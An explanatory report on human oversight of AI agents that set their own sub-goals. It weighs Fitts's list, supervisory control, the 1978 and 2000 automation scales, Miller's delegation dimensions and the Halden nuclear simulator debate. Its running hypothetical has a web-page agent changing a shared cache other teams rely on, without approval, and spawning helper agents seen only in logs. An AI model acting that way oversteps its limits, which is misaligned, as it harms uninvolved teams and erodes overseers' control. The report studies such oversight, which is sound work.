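# Human oversight of AI agents that set their own sub-goals, and the limits of levels of automation and other control models

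## What it means to oversee an agent that sets its own sub-goals

Human oversight of a machine is a person's ability to understand, steer, stop and correct it while it is in use. Human factors, the study of how people and equipment work together, has dealt with the subject since the 1940s, first in cockpits and air traffic control and later in power stations, factories and spacecraft. Most of its models describe machines whose designers decided beforehand what the machine could do. An AI agent, which is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions with tools, is harder to describe this way because it chooses sub-goals, intermediate aims that no person gave it. It is unsettled how much of the older work applies to such agents.

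### Automation, autonomy and agents

Automation means that a machine performs a function that a person performs or could perform, as a dishwasher does. Autonomy is about independence. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies report on military teams of people and AI, describes autonomy in terms of whom an agent is independent from and what it is free to do. A spacecraft that puts itself into a safe mode when it detects certain faults has high autonomy for that one action, even if it contains no AI. A person who may act only on an order has low autonomy for that action, however clever they are.

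AI agents combine the two in an unusual way. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes them as systems that plan procedures of many steps, break a goal into sub-goals, use tools and coordinate with other systems, without asking permission at each step. Because autonomy applies to particular actions, it is more useful to ask whether an agent may change a given setting without checking with anyone than to ask whether it is autonomous.

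In a hypothetical case, a product team asks an agent to make a web page load faster and gives it access to the code and the server settings. The agent decides to measure the traffic first, then rewrites how the page handles images. Next it changes a setting of the cache, which stores ready-made copies of pages so that the servers don't have to build every page anew. Other teams' pages depend on the same cache. Finally, the agent starts two helper agents and gives each part of the work.

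The team chose only that the page should load faster. It did not choose to start with traffic, to treat images as the main problem when the database might have been to blame, or to include the shared cache in the job. It also did not decide how many agents would work on the job or what the helpers could access or change. Most of this is harmless, and a competent engineer might have done several of the same things without asking, but the cache change is a problem because it affects people outside the team who never agreed to it.

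### Fitts's list and function allocation

Function allocation means deciding which parts of a job go to people and which to machines. Its best-known tool dates from March 1951, when a group of ten psychologists under Paul Fitts of Ohio State University wrote a research plan for American air traffic control. In it, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, set out what each side did better:

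| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding fast, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
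| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Fitts and colleagues hedged their list more than its fame suggests. They compared people with the machines of their day, admitted that nobody could foresee what engineers would build next, and warned that some of their statements were little better than informed opinion.

Fitts and colleagues wrote that a machine has only as much flexibility as its makers built into it, and attempts only as many kinds of solution as its designer planned for. This assumption behind their list does not fit the web-page agent well. Its makers gave it general abilities, but no designer planned the cache change. The agent improvised, and the table puts improvising in the people's column. The list offers little help in judging whether the agent improvised well, because functions must be listed before they can be allocated,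 and here they became known only as the agent worked.

Another principle in the 1951 report has aged better. Other things being equal, the best-informed person should decide, and decisions should be made close to where the information arises. Fitts and colleagues had pilots and ground controllers in mind. The pilot knows about ice on the wings, and the controller knows about traffic over a wide area. In the web page example, the principle supports letting the agent choose how to compress an image, since it has just measured the images. It also supports leaving the cache decision to the other teams, who are the best informed about it.

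Fitts and colleagues were also pessimistic about people as monitors. Someone who watches for long periods with little to do becomes bored and inattentive and may fall asleep, yet in an emergency must already understand what has been happening for the past few minutes. They therefore proposed that machines should monitor people, for example by making it impossible for a controller to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. But Morris Viteles, who chaired the sponsoring committee, expected readers to question the claim, and the report lists it among the hypotheses that still needed testing in workplaces such as power plants.

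The list still comes up in arguments about AI. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a March 2026 Financial Times column in The Straits Times, cites it while discussing the common remedy of leaving final decisions to people. The column notes that Amazon reportedly requires a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. This is the old style of function allocation, which assigns production to the machine and judgment to the person. The column raises the concern that agents produce work faster than people can review it, and that people tend to trust machines even after a warning.

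### Supervisory control and its five functions

By the 1980s, the person in many control rooms no longer operated the process directly. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, described the new job as supervisory control, by analogy with a manager who gives staff general directions and gets summaries back. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) gives a strict definition in which a person sets the starting conditions, makes occasional adjustments and receives information from a computer that itself closes a control loop. This means that the computer measures a process, acts on it and measures again without waiting for the person. Its simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses a button to stop the automatic doors from closing.

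The supervisor's work has five functions:

1. Plan: decide what the computer should do, and set sub-goals that serve the overall goal.
2. Teach: turn the plan into instructions for the computer.
3. Monitor: watch the automatic work and make small adjustments.
4. Intervene: break in to stop a task, start another or take over by hand.
5. Learn: use the experience to plan better next time.

Sheridan and Hennessy call the second function instructing, while Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, calls it teaching and counts discovering that the machine has failed or finished as a separate function. The functions run at different speeds. The supervisor makes small adjustments continually while monitoring, takes longer to go from an intervention to new instructions, and takes longer still to work lessons into plans.

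In this scheme, setting sub-goals is part of planning, which is the person's job. Sheridan and Hennessy therefore conclude that a supervisory control system can never be completely closed, because the human supervisor must be able to set sub-goals. They wanted computers to help by suggesting possible courses of action, or at least by laying out the likely results of each, but the supervisor would still choose. The web-page agent considers the options, picks one and carries on, so much of the planning has moved to the machine, even though the team is still called the supervisor.

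The agent can also change the structure below the supervisor. Sheridan and Hennessy stress that one person with one computer can direct many lower-level controllers, an arrangement they call fanning out. In a plant, engineers design those branches before anyone switches the system on. Here, the first agent added two branches itself when it created the helper agents, and the team may learn of them only from a log.

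Monitoring is difficult for a different reason. Baum and colleagues apply the five functions to agents and argue that a person who reviews every action gives up the independence that made the agent worth using, while a person who reviews only overall patterns may see a harm too late. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of items of a researcher's correspondence an hour. If the researcher had to approve each reply, they would be doing the job themselves again. The argument is based on how agents work, not on an experiment. A supervisor can partly address the problem by reviewing only a few actions. The product team, for example, would have been content to approve only the cache change. But someone would have had to anticipate that change, or the agent would have had to recognise that this edit was unlike the others.

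### Situation awareness

A supervisor who intends to step in has to know what is going on. Human factors researchers call this situation awareness, and the usual definition, from Mica Endsley's 1995 work, has three levels. Lou, Lu and colleagues summarise them in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (2026) as perceiving the cues that matter for the task, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. For groups, team situation awareness concerns how well the members' understandings of the situation fit together.

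For the web page, the first level is noticing that the cache setting has changed. The second is understanding that other teams' pages rely on it. The third is foreseeing that one of those pages will show customers yesterday's prices after the next update. An engineer can reach the first level without the others, for example by reading the new cache value in a log without knowing who else uses the cache.

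Automation tends to erode this awareness, for reasons researchers knew long before AI agents. In *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013), the psychologist Christopher Wickens gives two reasons. People who rely too heavily on a machine stop looking, which harms perception. People also remember actions less well when they did not come up with them, which harms comprehension. Wickens considers the loss far from inevitable, and points to clear displays and to training that prepares operators for the unexpected. The evidence comes from aviation and similar systems, so the size of the effect may differ for someone supervising a software agent. But the second mechanism looks very relevant, because an agent that sets its own sub-goals takes many actions that its supervisor did not think of.

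### Bounded autonomy

The older models work best under four conditions, which this report calls bounded autonomy. Someone can list the machine's possible actions beforehand, its decision rule stays fixed unless a person changes it, its decisions come at points a person can see, and someone settles who has authority over what before the work starts. This list is the report's own summary, not an established definition. The first two conditions draw on the contrast Lou and colleagues make between agents and earlier AI, which met both. The third comes from Baum and colleagues, who observe that existing models of oversight presuppose identifiable points for intervention. The fourth is implicit in any scheme that assigns tasks in advance.

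| Condition | Thermostat | Aircraft autopilot | Web-page agent in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listable actions | Heating on, heating off | Control movements within built-in modes, such as holding a height or heading | Any command its tools accept, including programs it writes and agents it starts |
| Fixed decision rule | Heat when the room is colder than the set temperature | The crew picks the mode; the rules within each mode stay the same | Priorities shift with what the agent finds |
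| Visible decision points | One switch at one threshold | The panel shows the mode, though a crew can misread it | The cache change is one edit among many |
| Authority settled beforehand | The householder sets the temperature; the device runs only the heating | The crew commands the aircraft and can disconnect the autopilot | The team owns the page; nobody mentioned the cache |

An autopilot constantly makes small corrections that no pilot approves one by one, yet it meets the four conditions fairly well. The crew knows what kind of correction each mode produces, so it can check the mode and the flight path instead of each correction. A machine can therefore take over a great deal of work and remain bounded. A measure of how much it takes over, such as the ten-level scale that Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978, does not by itself show whether the conditions hold.

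Agents can also fail the second condition between jobs. Lou and colleagues point out that a developer may update the underlying model, rewrite its standing instructions or give it new tools, and that an agent's stored memory of earlier work may change what it prioritizes. A team that has learned how its agent behaves in spring may find that it behaves rather differently by autumn, even though its name hasn't changed.

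Bounded autonomy is a matter of degree. The product team could restrict the agent to the page's own files, forbid helpers and require approval for any shared setting. The agent would then be much closer to the autopilot, especially in its authority and the visibility of its decisions, but it would still choose how to handle the images. If the page's real problem were in the cache, the agent could not fix it without coming back to ask.

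### Adaptive automation and adaptive autonomy

Hancock and colleagues define adaptive automation as assigning functions to person and machine in real time, to manage the person's workload and improve performance. It grew out of dissatisfaction with one-time divisions of work based on approaches like Fitts's list, and the US Navy funded early experiments with it for cockpits. In one design, sensors record an operator's brain activity, heartbeat and eye movements, and a trained classifier uses these signals to estimate whether the operator is overloaded. If so, the system provides automation to help. Tasks can move between person and machine during operation, but the designer has already decided which tasks can move and what the machine does with them.

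Lou and colleagues use "adaptive autonomy" to describe an agent revising its own plan, sub-goals or priorities while it works. The field already had many related terms before AI agents. Sheridan (2011) tried to sharpen the distinctions among five of them in *Adaptive Automation, Level of Automation, Allocation Authority, Supervisory Control, and Adaptive Control*.

In the web page example, a program under adaptive automation might take over image compression when the engineer is too busy and hand it back when the workload eases. The task stays the same, and the engineer has to keep track of who is doing it. Under adaptive autonomy, the agent finds that the page is still too slow after compressing the images and starts working on the cache. The agent has given itself a new task rather than taking one over from the engineer, so an engineer who checks only who is responsible for the images will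 miss the change.

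## The ten-level scale of 1978 and the four-stage model of 2000

The best-known measure of how much a machine takes over from a person comes from work on undersea vehicles. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people could control vehicles that search the seabed and recover objects from it. Such a vehicle is a teleoperator, a machine with sensors and motors that a person operates from a distance. In the 1970s divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and their death rate in the North Sea was alarming. Remote arms were safer but clumsy. Murky water hid the work from the cameras, and the link to the surface added delay and noise.

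A computer on the vehicle could do only part of the job. Many undersea tasks differ each time, so engineers could not automate them once and for all, and no robot could work them out alone. The practical problem was how to divide a task between the operator and the computer.

At MIT's Man-Machine Systems Laboratory, T. L. Brooks was developing SUPERMAN, a system in which an operator taught a mechanical arm a routine and then started it with a button. In one routine, the arm gripped a nut, turned it half a turn and pulled gently. If the resistance exceeded a set limit, the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm let go, returned to its starting position and repeated the sequence. Otherwise, the nut was free and the routine ended. The operator chose every step and set the resistance limit.

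### The ten levels

Sheridan and Verplank's table describes each level in words and has separate columns for what the human does and what the computer does, with arrows between them. The entries include requesting options, getting them, selecting one, approving it, starting the action and telling the human about it. Most people know a shorter version with a single column, which appears in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. In paraphrase, the two run as follows:

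| Level | Table of 1978 | List of 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out | The computer gives no help; the person takes every decision and action |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options | The computer offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | The computer helps work out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow | The computer narrows the options to a few |
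| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not carry out | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and informs the person in plenty of time to stop it | The computer gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then carries it out |
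| 7 | The computer does the whole job and must tell the person what it did | The computer acts, then must inform the person |
| 8 | As level 7, but it tells the person only if asked | The computer informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | As level 7, but it tells the person only if it decides that they should know | The computer informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | The computer does the whole job if it decides that the job should be done, and tells the person if it decides that they should know | The computer decides everything and acts on its own, ignoring the person |

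Suppose a mechanical arm has to free an instrument that lies under a rock. At level 1 of the 1978 table, the operator works out how to do it and the computer moves the arm. At level 2 the computer finds possible grips, at level 3 it also recommends one, and at level 4 it selects one that the operator can use or ignore. At level 5 the arm may grip only after the operator agrees, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the operator stops it. From level 7 upwards the computer needs no consent, and the levels differ mainly in how much the operator learns afterwards.

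The scale therefore combines permission and reporting in one number. A machine that moves from level 7 to level 9 gains no new power to act, but its operator may know much less.

### What the shorter list left out

The nut routine belongs at level 1 of the 1978 table because the operator makes all the decisions and the computer only carries them out. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) describes the lowest levels of the 1978 table in the same way. The routine has no obvious place on the 2000 list. At level 1 of that list, a person makes every decision and takes every action, but in the nut routine the arm does all the physical work and gives no advice. The 2000 list dropped the distinction between deciding and acting, which Parasuraman and his co-authors restored elsewhere in their model by treating the two as separate stages.

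Other changes are easier to overlook. The computer first recommends a single option at level 3 in the older table but at level 4 in the newer list, so a researcher who reports "level 3" needs to name the version. At level 6, the older table gives the operator "plenty of time" to stop an action, while the newer list gives only a limited time. If an operator needs a minute to understand the situation, a five-second countdown would fit the newer wording but not the older.

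The 2000 list also dropped the 1978 table's column for the human's actions. From that column a designer could see, for example, that an operator who received a recommendation from the computer still had to select an action and start it. Almost every line of the 2000 list describes only the computer, so the designer has to infer the person's part from what the computer doesn't do.

Both versions circulate under Sheridan and Verplank's names. Ben Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) prints the 2000 wording as a summary of their levels, while Designing Buildings, a wiki for the construction industry, credits them with a list that begins with the older wording. Shneiderman objects that the scale has only one dimension and treats full automation as the goal. He proposes separate scales for human control and automation, so that a designer can aim for high levels of both.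 His objection about the single dimension fits the short 2000 list better than the 1978 table, which at least set out the human's work beside the computer's.

Sheridan's later textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, explains that he and Verplank created the scale to counter the popular idea that a system is either automated or it isn't. Critics had complained that the levels gave no guidance for designing systems, and Sheridan replies that they were never meant to. On this account, a higher level is no better than a lower one. But a scale numbered from one to ten does suggest that higher is better, and Shneiderman is probably right that many readers took it that way.

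### Four stages and a level for each

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens did want to help designers. They noted that the ten levels mostly concern choosing and carrying out actions, although machines can also take over the work that comes before a choice. They divided the whole into four stages, based on a simple account of how people process information:

1. Information acquisition: sensing and recording data, and sorting or highlighting it.
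2. Information analysis: drawing conclusions from the data, for example by predicting where an aircraft will be in ten minutes.
3. Decision selection: choosing among possible actions.
4. Action implementation: carrying out the choice.

Each stage can have its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. A system might gather all the data and still leave every choice to a person. The ten-level list fits decision selection best, and automation in the other stages ranges continuously from low to high.

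To find suitable levels, a designer picks a stage and a provisional level for it, then asks what that level would do to the person using the system. Parasuraman and his co-authors put these effects first because automation changes a person's work as well as replacing some of it. Their primary criteria are:

- Mental workload: automation can reduce it, but a system that is awkward to set up or supervise can add to it.
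- Situation awareness: people may follow events less closely when a machine makes the decisions.
- Complacency: people may trust a machine that is usually right so much that they stop checking it.
- Skill: people who no longer make a kind of decision may become worse at it.

If the provisional level does badly on these, the designer changes it. Levels that pass must then meet secondary criteria, chiefly the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong decision or action. The designer may repeat the process several times, and often arrives at an upper limit for each stage instead of a single correct level.

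Air traffic control was one of their examples. Suppose a climbing aircraft may come too close to another in the next sector. The model allows a high level of automation for acquiring and analysing information if the system proves reliable. A computer can collect the positions of both aircraft, predict their paths and warn the controller of a conflict, which saves the controller a lot of mental arithmetic.

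The decision is different because a mistake could cause a collision. Parasuraman and his co-authors would allow high levels of decision automation only in low-risk situations. In other situations, they would have the computer do no more than recommend a preferred solution, which is level 4 of their list. If it also chose and sent the instructions, controllers might gradually stop working out solutions themselves. They would then be badly prepared to separate the aircraft on their own when the computer failed.

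How far to automate the action depends on how far the decision is automated. Once a controller has chosen an instruction, there is little harm in letting the system transmit it at the press of a key. But if the designer lets the computer make risky decisions, then under the model the last stage should have a more moderate level of automation. The controller then has to act before the instruction goes out, which gives them one more chance to notice a mistake.

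Parasuraman and his co-authors made an exception for emergencies that leave people no time to respond. A nuclear reactor's protection system, for example, can lower the control rods and shut the reactor down without waiting for an operator.

The recommendations are based on automation's expected effects on controllers, which experiments can test. A later study in a nuclear control-room simulator tested whether higher levels of automation make failures worse.

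In their paper's abstract, they say the model offers an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and to what extent. In the text, however, they state that it does not prescribe what a designer should or should not automate in a particular system. The two statements are compatible because the model sets out questions for the designer to answer in a given order. Two designers could follow the same steps and choose different levels of automation because one worried more about workload and the other about loss of skill.

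### Rating the web-page agent

Suppose the team has configured the web-page agent to ask before it changes the page's code, but not before it runs a measurement, edits a server setting or starts a helper. The agent records its actions in a log that anyone on the team can open. When it finishes, it also sends a summary of whatever it judges important. On the 2000 list, its sub-goals might get these ratings:

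| Sub-goal | Arrangement | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the traffic | The agent acts; an engineer who looks in the log can find out | 8 |
| Rewrite the image handling | The agent proposes a change; an engineer approves it | 5 |
| Change the shared cache | The agent acts and mentions the change if it judges it important | 9 |
| Start two helper agents | The agent acts; an engineer who looks in the log can find out | 8 |

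Even these ratings are debatable. The cache change is also in the log, so it would be level 8 for an engineer who reads logs and level 9 for a manager who reads only the summary. The helpers' own work would need further ratings. The four ratings average 7.5, which doesn't describe any of the sub-goals or show which one could harm another team.

The ratings can also change within an hour. After approving a dozen similar image edits, an engineer may tell the agent to stop asking about them. The same work then moves from level 5 to level 8, though the agent has not changed. If the engineer later becomes uneasy and turns approval back on, the level drops back.

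Ordinary software can mix levels too. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025), which covers tools for analysing data with charts, gives the example of Dupo, a program that helps people adapt a chart to different screens. Dupo works at different levels because it also has a module that recommends only one next step. The review sorts such tools by the ten levels but finds only five of the levels in its field. It adds that the higher levels, at which an agent selects and carries out an action by itself, have received less attention there. Most of the web-page agent's sub-goals fall at these higher levels.

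A rating depends on the arrangement between person and machine as well as on the task. *OS-MAP* (2025), a test for agents that operate a computer, has its own five levels and shows how an agent could help change a desktop wallpaper at each one.

The four-stage model is more informative. The agent gathers the traffic data, concludes that images are slowing the page, chooses a way to rewrite them and writes the code. Automation is high at the first two stages and lower at the decision, where an engineer has to approve the rewrite. The engineer reviews the proposed solution, but nobody reviews the diagnosis behind it. If the database is the real cause of the delay, the engineer may approve a good image edit that barely speeds up the page.

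But the cache change and the helpers each have their own four stages, so four sub-goals already require 16 ratings. The team also could not have prepared all the ratings in advance, because it did not know the cache change would become a sub-goal.

The secondary criteria are still useful here. Parasuraman and his co-authors define the risk of a decision as the harm an error would cause multiplied by the probability of that error. A cache change with a one-in-a-hundred chance of showing customers the wrong prices could easily be riskier than an image edit with a one-in-ten chance of making a picture slightly blurry. A team that reasons this way could require approval for every change to a shared setting without having to predict which settings the agent will try to change.

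### Miller's objection to discrete levels

The difficulty also arises with other kinds of automation. In a 2017 reply to David Kaber in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, the human factors researcher Christopher Miller objected to any scheme of levels. He argued that relationships between people and automation vary continuously and in several dimensions, so a scheme of levels groups different relationships together and treats them as alike. His example was a common e-mail filter. He argued that assigning one level to the whole filter misrepresents what it does, and that assigning separate levels to the information-processing stages of its components does too.

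In one morning, a filter might delete an obvious fraud without notifying anyone, move a suspected advertisement to a folder the user can check, and leave a doubtful message in the inbox with a warning, so the user experiences three different arrangements. Even messages in the junk folder may differ, since the filter may have classified one with near certainty and another by a narrow margin.

Miller accepts that simplifying can be productive if it removes details that hide an underlying relationship, but he objects that researchers don't yet know enough about how people and automation interact to tell which details they can safely remove. Kaber had called for better models, and Miller concludes that those models must come before a good scheme of levels because they can't be derived from the levels. Jamieson and Skraaning, who also replied to Kaber, agree with him that models based on human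 information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems. This criticism applies to the four stages as well as the ten levels.

Levels can still be useful despite one counterexample. Sheridan and Verplank wanted to show that there are many possibilities between manual and automatic, and ten rough categories are enough for that. The web-page team could also use a level to limit one kind of action, for example by allowing nothing above level 5 for shared settings. Miller's objection is much stronger against giving an entire system one number and expecting that number to predict how people will work with the system.

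### Who decides what there is to decide

Suppose the agent had asked the team before changing the cache, proposing to keep stored pages for a day instead of an hour, and the engineer had approved because the number looked reasonable. The rating would fall from 9 to 5. In both cases, the agent made the cache part of the job, but the scale doesn't capture this because its ten levels only describe who settles a decision once it has come up.

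From level 2 of the scale, the computer can influence the choice by drawing up the options, because a person who chooses from its list may never think of others. But these are options within a given decision, such as keeping pages in the cache for an hour, six hours or a day. The list does not show what led the team to make a decision about the cache.

The highest level of the 1978 table is a more serious counterexample, because the computer does the job only if it decides that the job should be done. This gives the computer authority over whether to act as well as how. The 2000 wording, in which the computer decides everything, is too general to show whether it includes the same authority. The heading of the 1978 table limits the scale to a single elementary decision, so a mechanical arm at level 10 could decide that a nut was not worth removing, but it would not start inspecting a nearby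 pipeline on its own initiative. The original scale therefore covers a machine's choice to do or skip a known job, though only at the highest level, and does not cover the invention of new jobs.

A more generous reader could stretch level 10 to include inventing a sub-goal. The image work would then rate level 10 for adopting the sub-goal and level 5 for carrying it out. That would describe the agent fairly, but it would apply one scale to two different kinds of authority.

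Miller had separated these earlier. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, observes that Sheridan's levels mainly describe authority and reveal little about which tasks or goals the machine has. He proposes three dimensions:

- Authority: how freely the machine can act without approval or review.
- Abstraction: how broad a task it receives. "Get me to LAX on Monday" leaves more to an assistant than an instruction to book a particular kind of flight on a particular website.
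- Aggregation: how much money, equipment or other resources it may use.

More automation can mean an increase in any of the three. Miller's main example is a mission to photograph a target with an uncrewed aircraft. The supervisor can delegate the whole mission, one part of it, such as flying to the target, or individual legs of the route. The machine's authority can also differ between parts. For example, it may need approval for its plan to get an aircraft into the air, but then have full authority over the flight to the target.

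The web-page agent received a very broad task, so it would rate high on abstraction even if it had to ask permission for every edit. The abstraction rating captures what the ten levels missed. But Miller's scheme still relies on a hierarchy of tasks, which the designer in his example has drawn beforehand. Responsibility for a task normally includes the smaller tasks below it. Nobody had drawn such a hierarchy for the web page, and the team and its neighbours would disagree about whether the shared cache falls under "make this page faster".

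The resource dimension is more helpful with the cache. Miller notes that some resources are shared, and that a subordinate may be allowed to use them only after coordinating with others. If the team had classified the cache as one of these resources, the agent would have had to consult the other teams before changing it, however much freedom it had with the images.

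## A nuclear control-room test of whether higher levels make failures worse

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens advised designers to limit the automation of risky decisions, partly because they expected operators to be badly prepared when it failed. Researchers call the general form of this prediction the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher a tree is, the harder it falls. More automation should improve performance and reduce the operator's workload while it works, but performance should suffer more when it fails, because the operator has lost situation awareness.

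Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), give the example of a system that helps surgeons find their way during an operation. Surgeons with a highly automated version should work faster and more accurately than those with a simpler one, but should do worse if the system makes a mistake.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). As the National Academies summarise her argument, more advanced automation makes the human contribution more crucial but makes people less likely to have the manual skills they need. After long periods in which the machine did the work, they take over when the workload is high and the problem needs advanced thinking.

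Better automation would fail less often, but Endsley argued in 2017 that it makes part of the problem worse. Her automation conundrum is that as automation becomes more extensive and reliable, the people overseeing it become less likely to know critical information and to be able to take over. An operator whose system fails once in five years, rather than every week, gets no regular practice and has no good reason to keep watching.

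Bainbridge and Endsley describe the out-of-the-loop problem, in which a person supervising automation knows too little about the situation to notice trouble or take control. Over-reliance and reduced involvement contribute to it, and the National Academies add poor feedback from the system. Automation also frees people to do other tasks, which then compete for their attention, and organisations often want automation for this reason.

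### The 2014 meta-analysis

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments to see whether the trade-off held across them. They compared systems by their degree of automation, which rises with both the level of automation and how late it comes in the four stages from acquiring information to carrying out an action. A system that recommends a treatment to a doctor therefore has a higher degree than one that only diagnoses the patient. Onnasch and her colleagues saw no way to compare a high level of automation at an early stage with a low level at a late stage, but none of the 18 experiments required this.

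They included experiments from 1990 onwards that compared at least two degrees of automation and measured at least one relevant outcome. Few of them reported effect sizes, so the usual method of averaging those was not available. Instead, Onnasch and her colleagues ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by result, and treated differences that were not statistically significant as ties. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which is +1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other, and 0 when there is no relation. The averages were as follows:

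| Outcome as the degree of automation rises | Experiments | Average tau | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | under 0.001 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

All four averages point in the predicted direction, but the evidence is uneven. The workload result narrowly missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05 and the awareness result narrowly met it, even though the tests looked for an effect only in the predicted direction. Tau also doesn't show how much performance changed. An experiment in which each extra degree of automation slowed operators by two seconds could produce the same tau as one in which it slowed them by two minutes.

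Onnasch and her colleagues found the trade-off most pronounced in six experiments that compared automation for analysing information with automation for selecting an action. The average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. They concluded that where taking over by hand is a serious concern, operators should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions. But the −0.90 comes from only two of the six experiments, both by the Berlin group to which Onnasch and her co-author Dietrich Manzey belonged. That is too little evidence for a general rule about where automation becomes dangerous.

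They found no safe middle level of automation either. Some earlier researchers had recommended intermediate levels to get most of the benefit without the drawbacks, but in the combined data each increase seemed to add some risk.

### The experiment at Halden

All but four of the 18 experiments used students as participants. Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, doubted that the results would carry over to professionals in complex workplaces. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they tested the prediction with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the control room and the behaviour of a whole plant.

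The data were already many years old, and the experiment that produced them was not designed to test the lumberjack effect. In their 2018 slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning list the experiment under 2002 at the Halden Reactor Project's laboratory. They credit colleagues with leading the original studies and describe their own part as statistical reanalysis and reinterpretation.

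The automation was a computerised procedure system. Nuclear operators follow written procedures step by step, and this system helped them run a test of the plant's pressure relief valves. Each crew worked in four conditions, one manual and three with increasingly automated versions of the system. The researchers randomly assigned four variants of the scenario.

A scenario began with the valve test, which took about half an hour. The crew opened and closed 16 pilot valves and checked that the relief valves closed as expected. One pilot valve failed and left its relief valve stuck open, and the crew was supposed to shut a block valve coupled to it. A disturbance followed, such as a leak or an electrical failure, in which the plant depended on the relief system. With a valve stuck open, the plant could cool too quickly and lose coolant, so the crew had to shut the block valve fast. The reactor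 then shut down automatically, which activated the relief system again and exposed the same fault. Some crews worked out the solution and reused it, while others tried less productive approaches or never solved the problem.

The researchers measured response time, task performance, workload and situation awareness. They measured situation awareness with the Important Parameter Assessment Questionnaire (IPAQ). After each scenario, operators rated how important plant measurements, such as pressures or temperatures, had been to what happened. Their score depended on whether their ratings agreed with ratings experts had prepared.

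Higher degrees of automation did not make the crews measurably worse at handling the fault or change their workload. Contrary to the prediction, the crews' awareness increased with the degree of automation, and this trend accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in awareness scores. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

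### Five objections and the replies

Wickens, Onnasch, Manzey and colleagues welcomed a study with professionals but argued that it was not a proper test. Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion. The argument continued in print until at least 2024.

Wickens and colleagues objected mainly that the fault at Halden was a stuck valve, while the procedure system itself worked properly. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation stops working or gives bad advice. A system that helps operators manage faults, and keeps working during one, might well improve their performance.

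Jamieson and Skraaning have replied that the distinction is less clear in practice. Because of the stuck valve, the conditions for the next step were not met and the procedure system could not continue. From the operators' point of view, they had lost its help. This is a reasonable description of how automation fails in a real plant, but the meta-analysis measured how people did a task by hand after the automation for it broke down completely. Jamieson and Skraaning also seem to have been uncertain how to classify their result. Their 2018 comparison of studies lists the finding of no effect on task performance under routine performance, but in 2020 they reported it as performance during a failure.

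By then they stated that the study had no measure of routine performance, another of the objections. The lumberjack effect is a trade-off, and Wickens and colleagues argued that measuring one side of a trade-off is not enough to evaluate it fully. The missing measure limits what the study can show about the benefits of automation. It matters less for the claim that failures become worse, which researchers can test by comparing failures under different degrees of automation.

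An earlier experiment in the same slides, run in 2002 at a simulator belonging to the French utility EDF, measured performance in both routine work and failures. Participants did routine work more efficiently with automated procedures, and the degree of automation had no effect on their awareness, their workload or their performance during failures. But the reported statistics suggest a very small sample, the participants worked alone, and they didn't have to use the procedure system. The slides also describe the participants inconsistently, as licensed operators in one place and as mostly engineers in another.

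The awareness measure, IPAQ, drew the most detailed criticism. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. In their view, IPAQ partly measured general knowledge of the plant and missed the changing values that an operator needs to respond.

Jamieson and Skraaning replied that no awareness measure has been sufficiently validated for process control, and that people who knew the work in detail had developed IPAQ. They had avoided the more common method of freezing the simulation to ask questions because it might disrupt the crew. They also fairly noted that the meta-analysis had counted some operator errors as indirect signs of lost awareness. The objection is still a good one, because someone who remembers afterwards that a pressure was important may not have known its value at the time. The surprising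 rise in awareness is therefore weak evidence that automation kept the crews better informed.

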